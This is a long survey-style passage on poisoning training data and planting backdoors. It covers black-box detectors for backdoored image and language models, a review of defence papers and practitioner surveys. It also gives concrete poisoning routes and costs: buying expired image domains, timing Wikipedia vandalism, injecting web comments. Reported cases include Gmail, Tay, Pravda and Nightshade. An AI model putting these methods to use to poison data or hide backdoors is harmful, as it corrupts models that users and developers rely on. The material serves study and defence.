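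When Huang and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on models with three kinds of backdoor, its AUROC for telling triggered from ordinary pictures was between 0.77 and 0.79. On clean models it was between 0.42 and 0.51, as one would expect, because a trigger has no effect on them. But the method would still flag some ordinary pictures on a clean model, and the buses would ignore real signs for no reason. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model first, and screening its inputs only if it has a backdoor and the owner has to use it anyway.

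Results on a larger image collection varied greatly. With one architecture, SCALE-UP perfectly detected two attacks that subtly distort the whole picture, with an AUROC of 1.000. Against two other attacks, including a blended trigger designed to evade detectors, its AUROC was 0.515. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have tuned SCALE-UP as carefully as their own.

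Screening also acts only when somebody is using the trigger. Popovic and colleagues reject it for safety-critical systems because the first triggered picture may cause an accident if the detector misses it.

### Searching for a phrase

An unknown trigger phrase is much harder to find than an image patch, even though there are far fewer possible phrases. A 4 × 4 colour patch consists of 48 numbers with 256 possible values each, which gives more than 10¹¹⁵ patches. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives only about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases.

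A defender searching for an image trigger can often tell when they are getting closer. A patch with nearly the right colours may slightly raise the model's confidence in the attacker's label, so the defender can improve it one pixel at a time. But if the trigger is a five-word phrase, getting four words right may have no visible effect, and there is no obvious sense in which "violet" is nearer than "ladder" to an unknown trigger word. Without useful feedback, a defender making a million queries a second would need about ten billion years to try every phrase.

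A defender testing a traffic-sign classifier also has only 43 possible wrong answers to check. A backdoored language model may produce any text, so the defender can guess the trigger and still not notice that the output is what the attacker wanted.

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2025, searches for the attacker's answer rather than the trigger. A backdoored model has learned to produce the whole answer, so given the first few words, it tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and follows the most probable continuations. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that it reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models. However, BAIT needs the model's probabilities, and an attacker who knows about it can train the model to use parts of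 the answer in harmless replies. Another method, ICLScan, needs only 10 to 20 queries, but the defender must already know what type of output the attacker wants.

Hasan and Hossain's own study, from August 2026, tests a method that needs only the text of the model's answers. The defender types an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends each answer back as the next prompt in a new conversation, up to ten times. The defender hopes the text will drift away from jokes and towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning, including the trigger.

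The researchers fine-tuned six public models with 3 to 15 billion parameters (Granite-4.0, Llama-3.2, Mistral, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Phi-4). The planted behaviours fell into eleven categories, including data theft, sabotage and secret cryptocurrency mining. When a prompt activated a behaviour, the model answered with text that named the attack. They then ran 20 starting prompts on the clean and backdoored versions of each model.

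The loop found backdoors in five of the six models. It succeeded for 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and backdoored model (19.2%), while sending the same prompt ten times succeeded for only one. The loop also gave two false alarms on clean models, where harmless text contained words the detector treated as suspicious. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms, still found the backdoors in the same five models, and took 60% fewer queries.

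If every prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of success, all 20 would fail on a backdoored model only about 1.4% of the time. But the chances differ between models, and all 20 failed on one of the six models. More prompts help only if some of them can work on the model being tested.

The backdoors in this study were unusually easy to find. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,600 were malicious, and 1,435 of those concerned data theft. The triggers were plain requests such as "show my login credentials". One starting prompt that was meant to be unrelated asked for help with lost credentials, which is close to the most common trigger. But chains that began with a joke, a sum or a coffee recipe also reached a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 to plant a backdoor. There is no evidence here that the loop can find a rare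 phrase planted at that rate, and a conversation about coffee seems unlikely to drift into one by chance.

### What a black-box defender still has

All of these defenders work without the victim's parameters, but most of them have other resources that a real buyer may lack.

| Detector | What the model returns | Clean examples | Knowledge of the training data | Knowledge or assumptions about the attack |
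|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEVA | Labels | About 40 per class | Typical pictures of the classes | Small trigger, few affected labels |
| BPROM | Confidence scores | 100 to 1,000 for CIFAR-10, plus a set for another task | Enough to train 20 similar models | Trigger leads to one label |
| DeBackdoor | Confidence scores | About 32 | Typical pictures of the classes | A template that fits the trigger |
| ArcGen | Confidence scores | 45% of the training set in the tests | The overall distribution | Home-made backdoors resemble the real one |
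| SCALE-UP | Labels | Few or none | None | Trigger survives brightening |
| Output-to-input loop | Text | None | None | Defender recognises malicious output |

The attacker in these experiments is also often stronger than a data poisoner. Popovic and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, let her control all of training, and Hasan and Hossain assume that she fine-tunes the model herself before publishing it. Guo and colleagues let her add as many poisoned examples as she likes. An attacker who controls all of training could in theory plant one of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved no feasible set of queries can find, but these experiments used ordinary triggers.

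A detector that catches a strong attacker's backdoor may miss a weak attacker's. An attacker who controls training can keep going until the trigger works nearly every time, and the researchers usually made sure that it did. The person with the yellow squares can't do this, and her backdoor may work on only half of the stop signs. That is still dangerous for a bus, but the trigger could fall well short of the 95% score at which DeBackdoor flags a model. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of these weak backdoors, but also more of the accidental ones that clean models have, such as the patch that makes a model read other digits as an 8.

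## Reviews of the defence literature and surveys of practitioners

Researchers usually test their own new defences, on attacks and datasets they choose. Abad and colleagues examined the tests in 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, then reran some of the defences under the same conditions.

### What the papers test

Nearly 60% of the defences act on a finished model, and 33% change the training itself. Less than 5% either clean the data before training or combine two stages. Abad and colleagues regret this imbalance, because a defence that acts on a finished model starts only after the attack has succeeded.

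The town that bought a sign reader for its buses can't choose the stage at which it defends, and it needs a defence that works by queries alone. Abad and colleagues don't report how many of the 183 do, though their list includes at least four from the last section (AEVA, SCALE-UP, DeBackdoor and BAIT). The closest figure they give is that about 45% of 160 defences work on the model's inputs. That is probably far more than the town could use, because it includes methods such as Neural Cleanse, which needs the model's parameters to search for a trigger.

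The papers tend to assume that the defender has resources that somebody who downloads a model from a public repository rarely has. Many defences need extra models for comparison, which the defender often has to train from scratch. Methods that clean the data before training often need samples of the poison, and many other methods need clean training data. Abad and colleagues suggest that researchers should instead assume the defender has access to similar data that the supplier did not train on.

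More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both collections of very small images, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% used only those two, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three datasets.

About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This contradicts the introduction's claim that researchers almost never test against such attackers. However, researchers can consider an adaptive attacker without trying very hard to break their own defence.

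The two most common attacks in these tests, BadNets and the blended trigger, both date from 2017. Only nine of the 183 papers measure how well the attack is hidden, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run. Most don't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

### Running the defences again

In their own tests, Abad and colleagues tried 16 defences with public code against five attacks on four network architectures. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training set, and also ran the defences on unpoisoned data. The 2,798 runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing time, not counting two detectors that they tested separately.

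Without a defence, accuracy averaged about 75% on CIFAR-100 and 71% on ImageNet-1K. The attacks that worked at all succeeded about 74% of the time on each dataset. The table shows averages for some of the defences when 1% of the training set was poisoned. These averages include only the runs that finished, so the defences did not all face exactly the same tests.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-100: accuracy / attack success | ImageNet-1K: accuracy / attack success |
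|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Picks out a clean part of the training set | 12.3% / 22.7% | 70.8% / 0.2% |
| NAD | Retrains the finished model with some clean data | 64.5% / 33.2% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| PDB | Plants a harmless backdoor of its own during training | 64.8% / 36.7% | No result |
| I-BAU | Trains the finished model to ignore possible triggers | 40.2% / 24.6% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
| SCALE-UP | Compares answers on brighter copies of a picture | 63.2% / 62.4% | 19.6% / 84.7% |

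On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defence that stopped the attacks and kept the model accurate. I-BAU also stopped them but left the model useless. NAD's accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

However, the sign company should not simply adopt Metasift, because it ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its success on ImageNet-1K also covers only three of the five attacks, and those three all used false labels. The other two, including the only clean-label attack, rarely worked on ImageNet-1K even without a defence.

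SCALE-UP is the only defence in the table that the town could use. On ImageNet-1K, it failed to stop most attacks, and accuracy was only about 20% even without poisoning, presumably because the defence flagged most clean images.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its public code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose better settings. For instance, if the assumed limit is 500 poisoned images, the spectral method of Tran and colleagues removes 750 images from every class, more than the 500 in a CIFAR-100 class.

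Results also varied by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half the defences. A good result in a paper that reports a single run may therefore be due to luck.

The review covers nine leading conferences and no journals, so its percentages reflect what academics study more than what companies use. It also covers only backdoors, so it leaves out most work on label flipping and on poison without a trigger. The new tests used only images and fewer than a tenth of the defences. Even the lowest poison rate, 0.5%, means more than 5,000 poisoned images on ImageNet-1K, so the tests don't show how the defences would perform against the few dozen or few hundred examples that were enough in some earlier experiments.

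### How much the attacker should know

Abad and colleagues want researchers to test every defence against an adaptive attacker. The main argument is that defences don't stay secret. About 80% of the papers in their review come with public code, so an attacker can download the most likely defences and test attacks against them. Koh and colleagues showed that filters that had stopped older attacks failed against poison designed to get past them.

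Abad and colleagues warn that a defence can withstand a well-informed attacker and still fail against an ignorant one, and they recommend testing against simple attacks too. In their CIFAR-100 tests, BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack, still had a success rate of 93.8% against one clustering defence.

Critics reply that a real attacker rarely has so much knowledge or access, and that one who did would have easier options. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), which is about evasion, discusses a published attack on a healthcare system that would need help from the system's technical staff, and an attacker with that help could bypass the detection model altogether. It also argues that researchers hold attacks to a lower standard than defences. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases and finds that in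 some the attacker would have no reason to bother, and in others ordinary security measures could largely prevent the attack.

The best survey data come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, both of which a backdoor attacker needs.

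Grosse and colleagues compared practice with the attacks that Cinà and colleagues had reviewed. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training set, and in the other three the attacker could alter more. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers, the attacker could alter 10% to 30%, and in the other 12 the attacker could alter less. But fewer than 11% of the practitioners took 10% to 30% of their training data from public sources, and most took either less or much more.

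Even this comparison overstates the attacker's control, because a company may get a fifth of its data from the web without any one person controlling that whole fifth. Cinà and colleagues themselves criticise attacks that assume control of almost the entire training set, and consider attacks that need only a small fraction of it more realistic.

These figures are a good reason to distrust experiments with high poison rates, but a weaker reason to feel safe. The sign company could truthfully have told Grosse and colleagues that the person with the yellow squares has no access to anybody's training data. Yet among the practitioners whose data was closed to outsiders, about 17% still took more than half of it from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models from other suppliers, who may have trained them on poisoned data. Grosse and colleagues accept that the real threat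 may be larger than their respondents knew. The survey dates from mid-2023, and practice may have changed since. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls the poisoning of web-scale training sets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

Researchers can also study attackers between these extremes. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) proposes separately varying what the attacker knows about the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples, and how much she controls. Its targeted poisoning attack, which used correctly labelled, inconspicuous examples, worked against four applications and got past two defences. An earlier evasion attack became less effective under similar limits. Weaker attackers therefore don't always fail, and experiments are needed to find out which ones do.

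Much of this dispute comes from asking two different questions. To find out whether its filter can be beaten, the sign company should test it against somebody who knows how it works. But a 24% error rate under a worst-case attack is little help in deciding how much to spend on filters instead of, say, locks and passwords. For that, the company needs to know who could reach its data and what they would gain.

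### What practitioners fear and report

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning, and poisoning was their largest concern. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. They first asked about security worries without naming any attack, and poisoning came up only seven times. General worries about data and ordinary computer security were much more common.

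The survey described poisoning and asked respondents whether it mattered. The most common reason for dismissing it was that outsiders couldn't reach the data. Others doubted that anyone would want to attack them. The most common reason for taking it seriously was that it mattered for the respondent's own application. One respondent used AI for security and thought that tampering with the training data was among the best ways to get past the system. The survey also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, so such ratings only roughly measure informed concern.

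Twenty-four of the 139 respondents said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Only two of the descriptions they gave were of poisoning, and one of those was vague. In the other, a partner firm's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They didn't need a stand-in model or any knowledge of the algorithm to do this.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey with only 12 respondents, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning as the attack that best described the danger. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, though not necessarily poisoning. Concern was associated with education or work experience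 in security but not with a background in machine learning, though with so few respondents this is no more than a hint.

IO, a company that sells compliance services, surveyed 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US and reported in September 2025 that 26% of their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year.

Some of the difference from the 2022 survey may be real, since more companies now train or adapt their own models. But the figure is based on the managers' own reports, and IO has a commercial interest in alarming them. The 2022 survey shows how much such figures can fall when researchers ask for details. Surveys can also miss real attacks, because a company that has not noticed a backdoor in its model will answer "no".

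## Data collection on the open web, and reported cases

In most experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves, but a real outsider has to get it there first. Large image and language models learn from material that companies collect from the web, where anybody can publish, although most of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed thought outsiders couldn't reach their own data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of that web material somebody with little money and no inside help could control.

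### Pictures that change after somebody lists them

The publisher of a very large image collection often releases only a list of web addresses, each with a caption. Billions of pictures would take up hundreds of terabytes, and the publisher may have no right to copy them. Anyone who wants to train on the collection downloads the pictures from the original websites.

When a collection is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, the pictures at those addresses can change after the list is compiled. A website's owner has to keep renewing its domain name. If she stops, somebody else can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. People who download the collection after that get the new pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this "split-view" poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who trains on it see different pictures.

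They looked for expired domains in ten collections. The table shows five of them. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Collection | Year | Pictures | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 in total | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
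| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. New collections are not safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some domains expired in the meantime. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for $1,000 on the day it came out.

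An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the collection. Carlini and colleagues bought six such domains from each collection and recorded incoming requests for a year. They counted a visitor as downloading a collection only if it requested at least 90% of the collection's pictures on those domains, which excludes most ordinary web crawlers. They found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message instead of a picture.

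They then tested whether this much control was enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures to descriptions. The attacker in this test couldn't edit captions, so they chose entries whose captions already named the class they wanted. The model put the target picture in that class 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter reject a chosen picture, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

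Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack. They searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In CC-3M, they found one, which belonged to a domain trader showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found none, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with at least one changed image, so they could have missed a small attack.

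### Fingerprints, and bad edits in Wikipedia

The publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash of each picture to the list. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The user's download program recomputes the hash and discards any picture that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, who then added hashes to six of the collections. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the download program that accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains. However, three large collections released after the first version of their paper have no hashes.

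Checking hashes can reject harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes its hash, so a user who checked hashes would have thrown away 62% of the available pictures, most of them presumably harmless. Looser fingerprints tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one.

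A matching hash also proves only that the picture is the one the publisher saw. Checking hashes would not have helped the sign company, because the yellow squares were already there when it took its photographs.

Wikipedia has a related weakness. Many training sets use complete copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do so keeps the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied, and that about 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the bad edit. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

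The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect limits on editing speed and account blocks to keep a real attacker well below these percentages. But a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents, so an attacker could poison far less than 6.5% and still have enough.

Copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from edits timed this way, according to the paper. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the copies.

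Neither remedy works for the web as a whole. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies billions of web pages. It has no trusted earlier version of each page to compare with and no editors to correct the pages.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't need to own a website or edit an encyclopedia to put text on the web, because many pages accept comments from readers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in the training data of a language model. Developers discard most of the pages that a crawler collects, so the researchers followed the text through each stage:

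1. **The page has comments.** They examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl collection of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4%.
2. **The comment is in the extracted text.** A program removes menus, page layout and other clutter. In 71.9% of cases, the comment was still there afterwards.
3. **The page passes the filters.** Simple rules on length and repetition let through 28.8% of these pages, a language filter that keeps only English let through 40.4% of the rest, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of what remained. Multiplied together, these give 5.5%.

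The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the public training set whose filters Graf and colleagues used. They conclude that comments could affect more documents than the whole of Wikipedia contains.

This comparison assumes that the attacker can comment wherever comments appear. In another count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that anyone could use without an account. If the attacker used only those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. But the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. The filters also remove most clean pages, so the poison's share of the final training set would be higher than 0.13%.

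Graf and colleagues only simulated the injection, because posting on real websites could have harmed their owners and users. They replaced existing comments in saved pages with their own text, then ran the extraction and filtering programs. To check that posting works, they set up private copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with its default settings. Moderators and protection against automated posting would stop some comments on the real web. A company whose filters differ from Dolma 3's would also get a different result.

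The filters removed most pages, whether or not they had been poisoned. Pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the altered ones. To try to beat the filters, the researchers had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but the pass rate did not increase significantly.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Only 3.4% of them have comments, so she would post about 6,300 comments. But nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were far longer than Graf and colleagues' comments, which averaged fewer than 40 words and made ordinary claims.

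Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. A meaningless trigger phrase survived in only 6.7%, and random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore protects much better against the odd triggers used in backdoor experiments than against ordinary propaganda.

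### Why advertisements failed

Graf and colleagues found that web advertisements hardly ever get text into a training set, even though anybody can pay to put text on thousands of websites at once. Most web advertisements load only after a browser has opened the page and run its code. Common Crawl saves the page without running the code, so it usually captures an empty space. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages.

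They then opened 10,000 pages in a program that does run the code. This time most of the slots filled, but 75.9% of them were separate frames, whose contents don't become part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text on the page itself, but this was topic suggestions from Google and stray program code, none of it written by an advertiser.

### What the comments did to language models

To test whether such comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave each model new questions, each with two answers that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded which answer the model assigned a higher probability.

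Clean models preferred the attacker's company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this figure, before and after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. The poison rates are shares of all training tokens.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
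| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lower poisoning rate, 0.001%, the effect before instruction training grew with the size of the model. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so the smallest model saw about 26,000 tokens of poison and the largest about 520,000. The growth in effect fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters. At 0.1%, the effect was about the same for every size, perhaps because even the smallest model had seen enough poison.

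Training the models to follow instructions removed much of the effect, especially in the larger ones. At the higher poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. Each result comes from only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so the two or three points that remained in the largest model may be due to chance.

The results in the table come from poison written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Questions and answers without labels looked more like real comments and worked almost as well at first, but after instruction training the largest model showed no sign of them.

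Even 520,000 tokens would fill roughly 10,000 comments of this length, many more than 250, and the poison consisted of the same 40 texts repeated many times. The experiments show that a comment campaign could shift a small model's preferences, but they give little reason to think the shift would survive in a finished commercial chatbot, which is much larger and gets more training afterwards.

### Spammers who report their own spam as harmless

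Real attacks are harder to study than simulated ones because usually only the company that trained a model knows what it was trained on. Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, described attacks on Gmail in *Attacks against machine learning*.

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let similar messages through. This is label flipping, and the spammers could do it without seeing the filter. Google recorded at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

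These attacks were clearly aimed at training data. Bursztein does not report how many of the false labels the filter learned from, or whether more spam got through as a result. A company that had just been attacked this way would have good reason not to publish those figures.

He recommends limiting how many training examples any one user or small group can contribute. He also suggests running each new filter alongside the old one on the same mail before switching over, and testing it on a fixed set of trusted examples. None of these measures requires the company to know what the attacker is trying to teach the filter. The limit on contributions makes it harder to gain influence by sending more reports, although an attacker with enough fake accounts can get around it.

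Malware detectors that learn from submitted files face a similar problem. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces records from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one ransomware family. Somebody had used a program to generate many variants of one file and submitted them to a popular virus-sharing platform, where detectors might learn from them. Some of the variants didn't run, but they still counted as members of the family. The case doesn't show that any detector got worse.

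### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two other services on 23 March 2016. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Ingram (2016), in *Fortune*, quotes the company's first explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The MITRE record, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, attributes the messages to users who deliberately sent Tay abusive language.

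Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, looked through the tweets and the message board where users had planned their attacks, and published his findings on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the board had been trying to provoke Tay since about 11:00 that morning, with little success. At about 16:50, one of them discovered that Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me". Others then used this to make it say whatever they liked and spread pictures of the results.

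Thomas first wrote that Tay had also learned from this text and reused it later, but he corrected himself the same day because he could find no example. Davi Ottenheimer, who had pointed out the command before Thomas, argues in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* that the cause was a leftover rule Microsoft should have removed before launch.

This explanation doesn't cover everything Tay wrote. Thomas discusses a message that linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler without any such command. He thinks it was an ordinary mistake by a program that combines phrases from a large body of text. He had no access to Tay's code, so he can't rule out that Tay learned something from its users. But the worst messages required no learning, and nobody has published evidence that the users changed Tay's training. Tay is therefore a poor example of data poisoning, although people often cite it as one.

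### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it produces no articles of its own. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, in dozens of languages.

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argued in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* that the network seemed designed to flood language models. It based this partly on how hard the sites are for people to use. This is an inference about what the network's owners want, and it gives little evidence of whether they succeed.

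The most widely reported evidence of success came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of their answers.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the model's input. A false page can then affect an answer even if it was never in the training data, and the effect disappears once the search stops finding that page. NewsGuard's results point mainly to web search as the source of the false claims. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles, and a model normally can't identify which page it learned something from in training.

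The press often blurred this distinction. For example, the title of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard on "retrieved data". A chatbot may also have found a false story in the state media from which Pravda copied it, so the 33% does not measure the network's own effect.

Later tests were less alarming. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, which named Pravda as a source only twice. This doesn't contradict NewsGuard's test, which used different questions. NewsGuard chose stories that Pravda was known to have spread, so a search was more likely to find them. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asked whether the reports of successful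 "grooming" amounted to a moral panic.

In 2026, the American Sunlight Project estimated in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that chatbot users in the European Union see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. It multiplied survey figures on who gets news from chatbots by search statistics and several other estimates, so an error in any of these carries over into the total. The figure also does not separate the effects of training from those of web searches.

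Some evidence suggests that the material could have reached training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Most were in Russian or Ukrainian. A copy of Wikipedia would contain only the address of a linked article, not its text, but the link may help a crawler find the site or make a claim look better supported.

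*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a second study by DFRLab, a research lab of the Atlantic Council in Washington, found Pravda's pages in Common Crawl and reports "further signs of LLM ingestion". Pages in Common Crawl can still be filtered out before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the filters, which kept only English pages, removed about 19 out of 20 pages after text extraction. Measuring the effect of Pravda's pages on a finished model would require comparing it with a similar model trained without them, with web search turned off for both. Only the companies that train the models can easily do this.

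Evidence of intent is also better than it was in 2025. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. The plans include imitation encyclopedias and reference sites meant specifically for AI training data, and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The documents show that somebody proposed to poison training data, but not that any model learned from the pages.

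### Artists and protesters

Some people poison data openly, to stop companies from training on their work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that makes small changes to pictures before artists post them. A picture of a car still looks like a car to people and has an accurate caption, but to an image generator it has some of the features of a cow. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cows when users ask for cars. The attack needs no trigger because it affects an ordinary word.

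The attacker needs a public image generator as a stand-in to design the changes, but no access to the victim's model. In the researchers' tests, 50 altered pictures were often enough to make SDXL, a widely used open model, draw cows when asked for cars. Corrupting a word with false captions on unaltered pictures took 500 to 1,000 examples. The effect also spread to related words, so poison aimed at "fantasy art" changed pictures of dragons as well. After about 250 attacks on different words, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures.

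Shan and colleagues explain that even a huge training set has few examples of any one subject. In a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures. But 0.04% is still 240,000 pictures, so it is surprising that 100 altered ones could outweigh them. The result is easier to understand if a company updates an existing model with a smaller batch of new pictures, one of the two situations the paper covers.

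The inventors ran these tests on models they had trained themselves. Artists have since started using the tool, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, but the article reports no measured effect on any commercial image generator.

By 2026 the idea had spread beyond artists. TechRadar describes a growing online movement whose supporters want to make future chatbots less useful by flooding the web with misleading text and corrupted files. The movement targets training data rather than web searches. Again, the article gives no example of a model that got worse, and it notes that companies filter and review their data before training.

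Such a movement may also be less dangerous than its size suggests. The successful experiments repeated one trigger or claim many times. If thousands of people each post different nonsense, their contributions will resemble random errors, which harm a model much less than errors chosen to do damage.
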